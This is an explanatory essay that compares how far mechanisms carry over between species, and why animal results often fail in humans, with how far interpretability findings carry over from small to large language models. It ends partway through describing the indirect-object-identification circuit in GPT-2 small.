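One reason some mechanisms are shared across species is that other processes come to depend on them. A change to a protein affects every tissue that makes it, so a mutation that improves one process may damage several others. Changes to enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control when and where a gene is active, usually have narrower effects. *Understanding developmental system drift* (McColgan and DiFrisco, 2024) reports that many enhancers vary more between species than the genes they control. Dependence slows change but does not prevent it. *System drift in the evolution of plant meristem development* (van der Jagt, Oud and Vroomans, 2026) simulates the evolution of the gene network that maintains a plant's stem cells. Some links between genes became essential and then persisted for thousands of generations. Over longer periods, even these links could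 disappear as changes elsewhere in the network made up for their loss.

Some mechanisms are also shared because they do an indispensable job, so natural selection removes variants that do it badly. A protein can still change in ways that do not affect the job. Marcotte's group simulated the evolution of two proteins that bind to each other. An evolved protein could still bind to its partner's ancestral form for much longer when selection favoured binding than when it did not. This helps explain how proteins with quite different sequences can replace one another. But a particular gene can stop being essential while the job remains indispensable. McColgan and DiFrisco cite a comparison in which more than 20% of the genes essential to humans were not essential to mice.

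Mechanisms also last longer when they have few connections to the rest of the organism, because they can keep working while it changes. This may be why so many sterol genes were interchangeable. Each enzyme only has to make the right chemical for the next one, whereas the components of a large complex have to fit together physically. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the components of the alpha ring also have to fit together, and the human versions worked.

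### Many circuits for one rhythm

A small group of neurons in the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion produces a repeating three-part signal called the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely the properties of this circuit must be set for the rhythm to be normal. They simplified it to three model neurons and seven connections, then varied all ten. Six of them had five possible settings and four had six, so the number of circuits was

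5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000

The researchers simulated every circuit and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters. They counted a rhythm as normal if 15 measurements, such as the length of each burst of activity, all fell within two standard deviations of the lobster average. This was true of 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%. Among these circuits, six of the seven connections took every strength tested, from zero to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance). The seventh exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of them, and it is weak in real lobsters too. Most strengths still varied over the full range among circuits whose 15 measurements differed by less than 10%.

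A normal rhythm is therefore almost no evidence about the strength of most connections, although it is good evidence about one. All the circuits had the same basic plan, so the study gives more reason to doubt that quantities carry over than that the algorithm does. The study is also a simulation, and Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether searching a database of models can adequately show how real circuits are built. But Prinz and colleagues point to direct measurements in which the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals.

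Circuits that behave alike under normal conditions may behave differently when disturbed. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into a network of oscillating neurons, which shifts their timing and reveals how strongly they are connected.

### Drift and convergence

Sometimes the genes behind a trait change while the trait stays the same, which biologists call developmental system drift. McColgan and DiFrisco describe two ways this can happen. If an ancestor had two mechanisms that could each produce the trait, its descendants can lose different ones without affecting the trait. Alternatively, a single gene may influence two traits. Selection that alters one trait then disturbs the other, and further mutations restore the disturbed trait in a new way.

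The nematode worms *C. elegans* and *P. pacificus*, whose lineages separated about 250 million years ago, use different chains of signals to form the vulva. *C. elegans* uses EGF/RAS, while *P. pacificus* uses WNT, according to *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics*. In vertebrate embryos, a "clock" of genes that switch on and off in cycles marks out the segments that become the backbone. Researchers found between 40 and 100 such genes in each of mice, chickens and zebrafish. Only two of these genes cycled in all three species, although the same broad signalling pathways were at work in each. Whether the clock counts as conserved therefore depends on whether we compare pathways or genes.

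Drift also affects the comparison between mice and humans, the one that matters most to medicine. McColgan and DiFrisco describe a study of four proteins that control genes in the liver and have the same general role in both species. Depending on the protein, 41% to 89% of the sites it bound in one species were not bound in the other.

Nobody knows how common drift is. One large experiment disabled 1,333 matching genes in *C. elegans* and its close relative *C. briggsae*. The effects at first seemed to differ for 679 genes, but only 91, about 7% of those tested, probably work differently in the two species. Genes for core cell components were less common among the 91 than genes that regulate other genes or genes that evolved recently.

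In convergent evolution, by contrast, separate lineages evolve the same function without inheriting it from a common ancestor. Image-forming eyes arose many times (National Institute of Genetics, *Developmental Biology III*, 2012). The eyes of flies and mice form images with quite different optics, yet both depend on the gene Pax6, so convergent evolution can reuse older genes. Two species of *Heliconius* butterfly evolved matching wing colours that warn off the same predators. Both use *optix* to make red, but they regulate the gene differently.

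### When should we expect the same function, algorithm or parts?

The clearest case of a shared algorithm with different parts comes from cell division, where Lee and Nurse had found a shared part. Before an animal cell copies its DNA, a kinase partly disables an inhibitor called pRb. This frees E2F, a protein that switches on genes whose products finish disabling pRb. The resulting feedback loop commits the cell to dividing. Baker's yeast has the same loop, with Whi5 in place of pRb and SBF in place of E2F. *A comparative study of Whi5 and retinoblastoma proteins* (Hasan, Brocca and colleagues, 2014) describes Whi5 and pRb as unrelated proteins with no structural similarity.

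Medina, Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Punctuated evolution and transitional hybrid network in an ancestral cell cycle of fungi*, argue that yeast and animals inherited this loop from a common ancestor, although it looks like convergence. They searched hundreds of genomes and found E2F and pRb in plants as well as animals, which suggests that the common ancestor had them. Some early-branching fungi still have both sets of proteins. SBF resembles a viral protein and can activate genes through the sites that E2F uses. Medina and colleagues infer that a virus introduced SBF into an ancestor of the fungi, that both sets worked side by side for a time, so the loop could keep working throughout the change, and that the lineage leading to yeast then lost the old set.

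| What stays the same | Example | When to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Vulva formation in two worms | The organism still needs the outcome |
| Algorithm | The feedback loop that starts cell division | Few arrangements would work, or the parts can be replaced one at a time without stopping the process |
| Parts | Most sterol enzymes in yeast and humans | The species inherited them from a common ancestor, much else depends on them, and there is no spare mechanism to take over |

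These conditions make an outcome more likely but do not guarantee it. For instance, the same gene, Pax6, can start the development of very different eyes, so shared parts do not imply a shared algorithm.

McColgan and DiFrisco regard disabling the same gene in two species as close to a gold standard for detecting drift, but comparing only the final outcomes can still mislead. Disabling the gene *lin-39* leaves both *C. elegans* and *P. pacificus* without a vulva, but the cells that would have formed the vulva fuse with their neighbours in *C. elegans* and die in *P. pacificus*. Researchers discovered this difference only because they followed the cells.

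## Why do treatments that work in animals so often fail in people?

Drug development shows how well extrapolation works in practice, because researchers test many treatments in animals and later test some of them in people. Most of these treatments never become medicines. A treatment can fail for reasons unrelated to differences between species, though critics of animal research take the high failure rate as evidence that animals are poor models of people.

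### The overall record

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, combined 122 systematic reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Because development takes years, their main analysis used only the 281 treatments whose first animal study was more than ten years old. Of these, 50% reached a human study, 40% reached a randomised trial (one in which chance decides who gets the treatment), and 5% won regulatory approval. About one in eight of the treatments that reached a randomised trial gained approval. Nobody had tried the other half of the 281 in people, so they do not count as failures in people. *The 5% Problem*, a review of how researchers responded to these results, describes the 5% as a share of the treatments that succeed in animals, but Ineichen and colleagues did not restrict their sample to successes.

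The 5% also depends heavily on which diseases the reviews happened to cover. Treatments for circulatory diseases, including stroke, made up 166 of the 281, and only 1% of them gained approval. The figure was 20% for cancer, although this was only three treatments out of 15. An earlier review of animal studies in seven leading journals found that about a third held up in randomised trials and that a tenth of the treatments gained approval, according to van der Worp, Howells and colleagues (2010), in *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?*

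Ineichen and colleagues nevertheless report 86% agreement between positive results in animals and in people, based on 62 treatments with at least five animal studies each. Overall, 79% of the animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of the clinical studies and 50% of the randomised trials. For each treatment, they divided the share of clinical studies that were positive by the share of animal studies that were positive, and the pooled ratio was 0.86. This doesn't mean that trials confirmed 86% of the treatments. If eight out of ten animal studies of a drug are positive and seven out of ten clinical studies are positive, the ratio is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88, even if the three clinical failures were the largest and most careful trials.

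Animal studies and early clinical studies can often agree even though few treatments are approved, because early clinical studies are mostly small and often have no control group, while approval usually depends on more rigorous trials. Ineichen and colleagues think it more likely that animal studies and early clinical studies have similar flaws than that regulators demand too much and so exclude useful treatments. If so, some of the agreement is between two sets of unreliable results.

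### Four reasons for failure

The causes that van der Worp and colleagues discuss can be sorted into four kinds:

1. The result was false even in the animal. The experiment may have been too small or biased, or other researchers may have left negative results unpublished.
2. The result was true of the animal but not of people. For example, animal studies gave no warning of a severe side effect of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, because the virus that causes it does not occur in rodents.
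3. The disease that researchers induced in the animal was unlike the human one. Parkinson's disease develops slowly, but most animal experiments imitated it with a sudden injury to the brain. Planted behaviours in language models raise a similar concern.
4. The dose, timing or outcome measure differed. In research on cardiac arrest, animals typically received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4.

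A single failure can have several of these causes. The human trial can also be flawed, for instance if it had too few patients to detect a real benefit.

### How likely is a positive animal result to be true?

Many positive results would be false even if no experimenter made a mistake. Suppose that researchers test 1,000 treatments in mice and that 100 of them really work in mice. The experiments are small, so their statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect that exists, is only 20%. They detect 20 of the 100. Each of the other 900 treatments has a 5% chance of appearing to work, which adds 45 false positives. In general, if π is the share of treatments that work, w is the power and α is the false positive rate, then

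P(true | positive) = πw / (πw + (1 − π)α)

Here that is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.045), or 31%. The table shows how this percentage changes with better experiments, and with biased ones that make an ineffective treatment more likely to look effective.

| Power | False positive rate | True positives | False positives | Chance that a positive result is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
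| 20% | 5% | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| 20% | 15% | 20 | 135 | 13% |

In the middle row, 45 of the 65 promising treatments would fail in people even if people responded exactly as mice do. If half of the 20 genuine effects also failed to carry over, 55 of the 65 would fail, but the species difference would cause only ten of those failures. This assumes that the human trials are accurate and that no treatment works in people but not in mice. A high failure rate is therefore weak evidence about how different the two species are. The same arithmetic applies when interpretability researchers screen hundreds of attention heads in a small model and report the ones that pass a threshold.

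These inputs are only illustrative, but real experiments have often been weak in the ways that matter here. Van der Worp and colleagues cite reviews of several diseases in which generally a third or less of the animal studies reported assigning animals to groups at random. Even fewer reported blinding, where whoever judges the outcome does not know which animals were treated. At most 3% reported working out in advance how many animals they needed. Among animal studies in emergency medicine, those that reported neither randomisation nor blinding had over triple the odds of finding a benefit. But an analysis of stroke experiments on 15,635 animals found no statistically significant effect of randomisation or blinded assessment on the size of the reported benefit. It did find one for allocation concealment, which means hiding the next assignment from the person placing animals into groups.

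The literature looks better still because some poor results go unpublished. *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies Leads to Major Overstatement* (Sena et al., 2010) examined 525 publications on 16 stroke treatments. Only ten, or 2%, reported no significant effect on the volume of brain tissue that died. Without publication bias, imprecise experiments should scatter evenly around the average, so a shortage of imprecise experiments with poor results suggests that some went unpublished. The researchers used a method called trim-and-fill, which adds the probable missing results and recalculates the average. It added 214 experiments to the original 1,359, and the average reduction in dead tissue fell from 31.3% to 23.8%. Publication bias may therefore have inflated the benefit by about a third, though most of the apparent benefit remained after the correction.

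### Stroke

In *1,026 Experimental Treatments in Acute Stroke*, O'Collins, Macleod and colleagues (2006) examined the claim that everything works in animals and nothing works in people. They found 1,026 candidate treatments. Researchers had given 114 of them to patients and tested the other 912 only in the laboratory. The claim that everything works in animals is an exaggeration. In experiments that blocked an artery to part of the brain, the treatment beat the control in 62% of the results.

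The drugs given to patients had not clearly worked better in animals than the treatments tested only in animals. They reduced the volume of dead tissue by 31% on average, compared with 24% for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. For 51% of the drugs given to patients, clinical use was reported before any animal experiment of this kind, so many of the failures in people were not failed predictions from animals.

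NXY-059, a drug that neutralises reactive molecules called free radicals, was a fairer test. In animals, it reduced the dead tissue by 43% on average, and it met all ten of O'Collins and colleagues' criteria for how widely a treatment had been tested, including tests in more than one species, in old or diseased animals, and at least an hour after the artery was blocked. A large trial in patients, SAINT I, then found a benefit, but a larger one, SAINT II, did not confirm it. *Analysis of early phase and subsequent phase III stroke studies of neuroprotectants* counts 46 late-stage trials of drugs meant to protect the brain. The drug made no significant difference in 43 of them and did worse than the control in two. SAINT I was the only positive trial.

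The ten criteria measured the range of the evidence. They deliberately left out randomisation and blinding, so a drug could get a full score even if all its experiments shared the same error. Sena and colleagues also mention a later review that found four unpublished experiments on NXY-059, two of which showed no significant effect.

Ranking drugs by their animal results would not have picked out the ones that work in people. Alteplase, which dissolves clots, helps patients who receive it very early, but across 86 animal studies it reduced dead tissue by an average of only 4%. However, that average appears to include one hamster study in which damage increased by 1,250%.

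Animal experiments on stroke also differed from human trials in when treatment began, what researchers measured, and how healthy the subjects were. Van der Worp and colleagues describe a review of five drugs tested in animals and in trials with more than 12,000 patients. The animals received treatment a median of ten minutes after the stroke began, which is not feasible in a hospital. Researchers usually measured the animals' dead brain tissue one to three days later, whereas the trials mostly assessed how well patients functioned after three months. Up to 75% of stroke patients have high blood pressure, but only about 10% of the experiments used animals that did. Any of these differences could make a drug fail in people, even if the biology of stroke were the same in people and animals.

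Species differences do not seem to be the whole explanation. Ineichen and colleagues describe a review of 37 stroke treatments in which the benefit shrank between animal studies and early clinical trials, and shrank again between early and late-stage trials. The early and late-stage trials were both in humans, so the second decline must have another cause, such as weaknesses in the early trials or differences in trial design.

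### Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, or ALS, destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Most drug tests used mice that carry a mutated human gene, SOD1, and die young of a similar disease. Scott and colleagues (2008) took treatments reported to prolong these mice's lives and retested them with enough animals to detect a real effect. In van der Worp and colleagues' summary, most of the published effects were probably chance variation in average survival.

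Such noise can easily look like a drug effect. Suppose the lifespans of untreated mice have a standard deviation of ten days. The difference between the average lifespans of two groups of n mice each then has a standard deviation of 10 × √(2/n) days, which is 4.5 days for groups of ten and 2.2 days for groups of 40. With groups of ten, roughly one comparison in 20 would show a gap of nine days or more even if neither group received a drug.

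When a drug fails in both mice and people, the results match, so the failure is no evidence that the mouse is a bad model of ALS, but there are other reasons to think it might be. Only about 3% of patients have a mutation in the SOD1 gene, while the standard mouse carries 23 copies of the mutated gene and its disease may be so aggressive that only a drug acting directly on SOD1 could slow it. These mice may also be prone to infections. Several of the drugs that seemed to help were antibiotics or general anti-inflammatory drugs, so they may have prolonged life by treating some other illness.

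Several drugs had shown modest benefits in SOD1 G93A mice, but none had succeeded in patients. *Lack of Effect of Methylene Blue in the SOD1 G93A Mouse Model* argues that chance and selective reporting alone are unlikely to explain this, and suggests that the mouse may be a good model for patients with SOD1 mutations but not for others. Testing this idea requires a drug that reliably works in the mouse, and Scott and colleagues' results suggest that researchers had few, if any.

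### Sepsis

Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013), in *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, report that nearly 150 trials had tested drugs meant to block the inflammatory response in critically ill patients, and all had failed. To find out whether mice were a poor guide to the human response, they compared how gene activity in white blood cells changes in the two species. The human samples came from 167 patients with severe injuries, 244 with burns, and four volunteers who received endotoxin, a bacterial substance that triggers inflammation. The mice had corresponding injuries or received endotoxin.

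Seok and colleagues compared 4,918 genes whose activity had changed significantly in humans with their measured counterparts in mice. The squared correlation (R²) between the sizes of the changes was 0.91 between human burns and human injuries, but at most 0.09 between any human condition and any of the mouse models. Between 47% and 63% of the genes changed in the same direction in both species, when chance alone would give 50%.

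Takao and Miyakawa (2015), in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, analysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion because they used only genes whose activity had changed significantly in both humans and mice. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1,000 genes change in patients and only 300 of these also respond in mice, 240 of them in the same direction as in patients. The other 700 fluctuate at random in mice, so about 350 of them match the direction in patients by chance. Seok and colleagues' method would give 590 matches out of 1,000, or 59%, which is close to chance, while Takao and Miyakawa's would give 240 out of 300, or 80%.

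Seok and colleagues' method measures how well mice reproduce the whole human response, including the parts missing in mice. Takao and Miyakawa's measures whether the genes that respond in both species respond alike. Selecting those genes cannot by itself make their directions of change match, so the agreement is evidence of a shared response, but the selection excludes genes that respond only in humans. Researchers who compared only the features found in both a small and a large language model would likewise miss those found only in the large one.

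The choice of statistic made the disagreement look larger. Seok and colleagues reported R², while Takao and Miyakawa reported unsquared correlations. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, gives unsquared correlations of 0.14 to 0.28 for the first analysis and 0.36 to 0.59 for the second. Squaring the second pair gives 0.13 to 0.35, which is only modest support for Takao and Miyakawa's word "greatly". They also used a rank correlation, which compares the order of the changes rather than their exact size. This probably mattered less, since Seok and colleagues had also tried a rank correlation and got similar results.

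Weidner and colleagues later analysed the data a third time, in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research using gene set enrichment*. They blamed the contradiction on subjective filtering of genes and a lack of standard methods. They compared whole groups of related genes, which avoids setting an arbitrary threshold for which individual genes count as changed. According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, they concluded that the data could support comparisons with humans for some of the mouse models but not all. Mouse models may therefore differ too much for a single verdict to cover them.

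None of these analyses tested a treatment. A correlation over thousands of genes weights every gene equally, whereas comparative process tracing would focus on the stages that determine whether a patient recovers. Two species could respond alike to a drug despite differing in most genes, and the correlation between them could be high even if they differ in the one gene the drug acts on.

Some differences that Seok and colleagues describe bear more directly on treatment. Gene activity returned towards normal within four days in the mice, but took one to six months or more in the patients. The patients' burns covered a median of 53% of the body, compared with 25% in the mice, and the patients received intensive care and many drugs. The dose of endotoxin that kills most strains of mice is roughly a million times the dose that has reportedly sent a person into shock. Researchers can injure mice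 more severely or study the animals for longer, but they cannot remove a difference in sensitivity between the species.

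## Why might small and large language models learn the same mechanisms?

Humans and yeast share some mechanisms because they inherited them from a common ancestor. Most language models have no such ancestor, because developers usually start each one from random parameters. If a small model and a large one work in the same way, something about how developers make them must have led to the same result twice, as in convergent evolution.

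### What do language models have in common?

Nearly every language model is first trained to predict the next token, so mechanisms that directly help with prediction should appear in models of every size. Trott chose to study heads that attend to the preceding token partly because they are simple and obviously useful for prediction, even in a small model. The shared objective gives less reason to expect the same mechanisms for skills that large models learn in later training and small research models are never trained on.

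Models trained on overlapping data should learn shared features. Two models trained on the same web pages about France both benefit from representing France, while a model trained mostly on computer code might not. The data may not have to match closely, at least for images. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi joined layers from two image models through a small connecting layer. One model was trained on a general collection of photographs and the other on photographs of places. The combined model still performed well, and early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

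A shared architecture limits which mechanisms models can learn, and a shared optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, makes some of these more likely than others. We should therefore expect small and large models that share both to have similar parts, such as attention heads with the same function. We should expect less similarity when the design changes, as the design has between GPT-2 and frontier systems.

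Some small models are made from larger ones. In pruning, developers remove parts of a trained model and usually train the rest a little more. In distillation, they train a "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher". Pruning should leave the remaining components intact, perhaps even in their old positions. A student that starts from random parameters copies only the teacher's outputs, and it may compute them differently. Meta used both methods to make the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which it pruned from an eight-billion-parameter model. A mechanism found in the smaller model is therefore evidence about the larger one, although the larger one may have other mechanisms that pruning removed. GPT-2 small and the Pythia models were not made from larger models, so this reason for extrapolating does not apply to them.

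### The universality hypothesis

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that different networks learn analogous features and circuits when they train on similar tasks. Their evidence came from image models, many of which have curve detectors in their early layers, computed by analogous circuits. The proposal became known as the universality hypothesis. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue in *A Toy Model of Universality* that if the hypothesis is true, insights from small models will transfer to the most advanced ones. If it is false, they argue, researchers should put more effort into automated methods that work directly on the models they care about.

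Chughtai and colleagues tested the hypothesis on toy networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. One example is the group of 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings, a and b, and must output the single reordering ab that has the same effect as performing both. The researchers proposed that it does so in three steps:

1. It converts a and b into matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
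2. It multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when c = ab.

Each group has several sets of matrices that can serve as ρ, and a network can use more than one. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all the networks used this algorithm. But across 50 seeds on the reordering task, the networks differed in which sets of matrices they learned and how many. The researchers call this weak universality, meaning that networks learn solutions from one family, but which ones they learn is somewhat arbitrary. They found evidence against strong universality, the hypothesis that similarly trained networks all learn the same specific features and circuits.

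Later work questioned even the shared algorithm. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment for reorderings of five and six objects and found a different algorithm. In its account, neurons track whether the answer belongs to particular subsets of the group, such as all the reorderings that put a given object in a given place. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) then found structure that both earlier teams had missed and combined the two accounts. It also turned the combined explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's parameters. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on reorderings of five objects, while the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. Getting this far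 took three teams, even though the networks have only one hidden layer. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists the likelihood of a network learning each set of matrices as an open problem.

### Shared neurons and features

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that had the same objective, data, architecture and optimiser but different random seeds. This gave them a rough bound on how much sharing to expect between models that differ more. They recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. From each of these correlations, they subtracted the highest correlation they could get after randomly mixing the other model's neurons together. They called a neuron universal if this difference, averaged over the other models,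 exceeded 0.5.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.3%) counted as universal. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Some responded to a particular letter, for example, and one to medical text. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five seeds of GPT-2 small through training and found that the universal share rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way in to 5.7% at three quarters. The share depends heavily on the threshold. At the three-quarter mark, it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6.

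Despite these low percentages, the models could represent many of the same features along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to compare features instead of neurons, but the features an autoencoder learns depend partly on its random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of features matched between autoencoders trained with different seeds on the same layer of Llama 3 8B. A poor match between two models' features may therefore come from the autoencoders rather than from a difference between the models.

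In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) avoided the matching problem by training one set of features for four models at once. The models come from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families and have about one billion parameters each. The shared set explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activations as separate autoencoders did. However, the training procedure favours features that work for every model, so it could exaggerate how much the models share. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a bias towards shared features in crosscoders, an earlier kind of shared autoencoder. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) concludes that the standard crosscoder method overestimates shared structure when the models' activations differ substantially.

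Ognev and colleagues partly answer this worry by selecting each model's features independently after training. Feature strengths were still 1.8 times as correlated across models as those from separately trained autoencoders whose features were matched afterwards. This is good evidence that models of similar size from different developers can share many features, but much weaker evidence about models a hundred times larger.

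### Do larger models converge?

Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They named it after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive. They give three reasons to expect convergence:

- **Tasks.** Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options.
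- **Capacity.** If a best representation exists, larger models are more likely to find it.
- **Simplicity.** Training favours simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues hypothesise that the preference grows with size.

These arguments predict that large models will resemble one another, but not that small models will resemble large ones. In the capacity argument, small models may miss the best representation and settle on different ones. Huh and colleagues also found that image models that did well on many tasks represented images in similar ways, while weak models varied more. They expect systems built for a single narrow task to be exceptions to this pattern, and most toy models are built that way.

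They also offer a mathematical argument for one type of training, which teaches a network to distinguish things that occur together from things that don't. Under idealised conditions, the similarity between the network's vectors for items x and y comes to equal

⟨f(x), f(y)⟩ = log [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] + constant

The right-hand side depends only on how often the two items occur together. Networks trained on images or text from the same world should therefore learn the same similarities. The argument works only if images and text each preserve all the information about the underlying events, which real photographs and captions do not.

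To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues gave photographs to image models and the matching captions to language models. For each item, they found the k nearest neighbours in each model and calculated the share that both models had in common. Better language models agreed more with the image models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. That is still far above chance, since with 1,024 items and k = 10, unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, on any one pair of layers.

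Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that size alone can raise similarity scores. Some measures score unrelated representations as more similar when they have more dimensions. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, repeated the whole calculation, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. One widely used measure compares all the similarities between items at once. Its correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure based on shared neighbours. They concluded that models' representations increasingly match in which items are close together, but not in the distances between them.

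In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues object that this comparison changes two things at once, because the measure of neighbours is local and ignores distances, while the other measures are global and use them. They linked all the items in each model into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then checked which links appeared in both models. More capable models also had more of these links in common, so the convergence is not only local. The convergence weakened when the researchers also required the distances to match. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues attribute such conflicting findings to different criteria for alignment, and argue that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria independently trained models reliably meet. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*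 (2026) reports that the choice of test inputs matters as well.

Some form of convergence still holds up after these criticisms, but most of the evidence comes from comparing language models with image or video models. This is only indirect evidence about whether a small language model works like a large one.

### Similar representations, different mechanisms

Trott suggests that if the Platonic hypothesis is correct, larger and better language models might also converge on more similar mechanisms. His results fit this idea, since the development of the heads he studied was more strongly correlated between larger models. But a mechanism includes what a network does with its representations, so two networks with the same representations can still have different mechanisms.

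Addition on a clock face is a simple example. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes two mechanisms, the clock and the pizza, that earlier researchers had found. Both place the numbers around a circle. To add 2 and 4 on a 12-hour face, the clock mechanism adds their angles, 60° and 120°, and gets 180°, the position of 6. The pizza mechanism instead averages the two points. Their midpoint lies in the direction of 3, which later layers have to turn into 6.

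The difference matters when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A pizza network with only this circle could not distinguish the two sums, while a clock network could. Trained networks reduce the problem by using several circles with different spacings. Researchers who compared only how the two networks represent the input numbers would find a perfect match. They would have to examine or intervene on the next stage of the computation to discover the difference.

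Architecture also affects which of the two mechanisms a network learns. In McCracken and colleagues' experiments, the pizza networks had fixed, uniform attention and the clock networks had trainable attention. McCracken and colleagues argue that both mechanisms are versions of one abstract algorithm, in which neurons respond to groups of neighbouring answers and several circles together single out the right one. Whether the networks share a mechanism therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. That detail can be essential for predicting errors. *Math for AI safety* points out that two networks with equally low training error can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm each one learned.

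*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related philosophical objection that similarity between internal structures does not show what they represent. The structures may reflect a correlation in the data that is unrelated to the supposed content. The paper suggests analysing how a network uses a representation in a task, which would also help distinguish mechanisms.

### How good is the analogy with descent?

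In some ways, inferences from small language models to large ones are easier to justify than inferences from one species to another. Two transformers trained on web text were shaped by more similar causes than a mouse and a human were. Researchers can also retrain a small model with a different seed, dataset or architecture and see which mechanisms reappear, whereas biologists cannot rerun the evolution of mammals with one change.

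The analogy with evolution is limited because nothing makes a large model keep a small model's solution. Evolution tends to keep mechanisms that many others depend on, but a new large model starts from scratch. It may memorise answers that a small model has to compute, or compute exactly what a small model only estimates. A preference for simple solutions would make these differences less likely, but only where the small model's solution is both simple and good enough for the large one.

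Huh and colleagues cite a principle from Cao and Yamins that easy goals have many solutions and hard goals have few. Small models succeed mainly at easy tasks, which constrain the mechanism least. A small model's mechanism is therefore most likely to appear in a large model when it has few good alternatives and the small model already performs the task about as well as the large one.

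## Do known circuits reappear in larger models?

Before researchers can look for a known circuit in a larger model, they have to decide what would count as finding it. Trott takes his approach to this problem from neurophysiologists, who compare nerve cells in different animals by their gene expression, function, timing and connections. He proposes five axes along which components of two models might correspond:

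- Functional: the components do the same job.
- Developmental: they emerge at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they occupy the same layer, or the same relative depth.
- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configurational: they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations.

Trott treats shared function as the minimum requirement for calling two circuits the same. Agreement on the other axes makes the match more convincing, and disagreement can also be informative if it correlates with some other difference between the models.

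His study of heads that attend to the preceding token found closer agreement between models in timing than in position. He measured how strongly these heads had developed in 36 Pythia models (nine seeds of each of four sizes) at 16 points in training, and correlated the growth curves of every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, but here the rises also nearly coincided, starting only slightly earlier in larger models. Position varied even between models that differed only in their random seed. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others.

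### How GPT-2 small finds Mary

Researchers have compared the circuit for the John and Mary task, which they call indirect object identification (IOI), across models more often than any other. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of their test sentences. They traced the circuit backwards from the output with path patching, a version of activation patching that changes only what one component passes directly to another. They took the replacement activations from sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so there was no correct answer.

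For "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit works as follows:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, supply the same information by another route.
2. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) read this record and change the queries of the name-mover heads, so that those heads pay less attention to "John".
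3. The name-mover heads therefore attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

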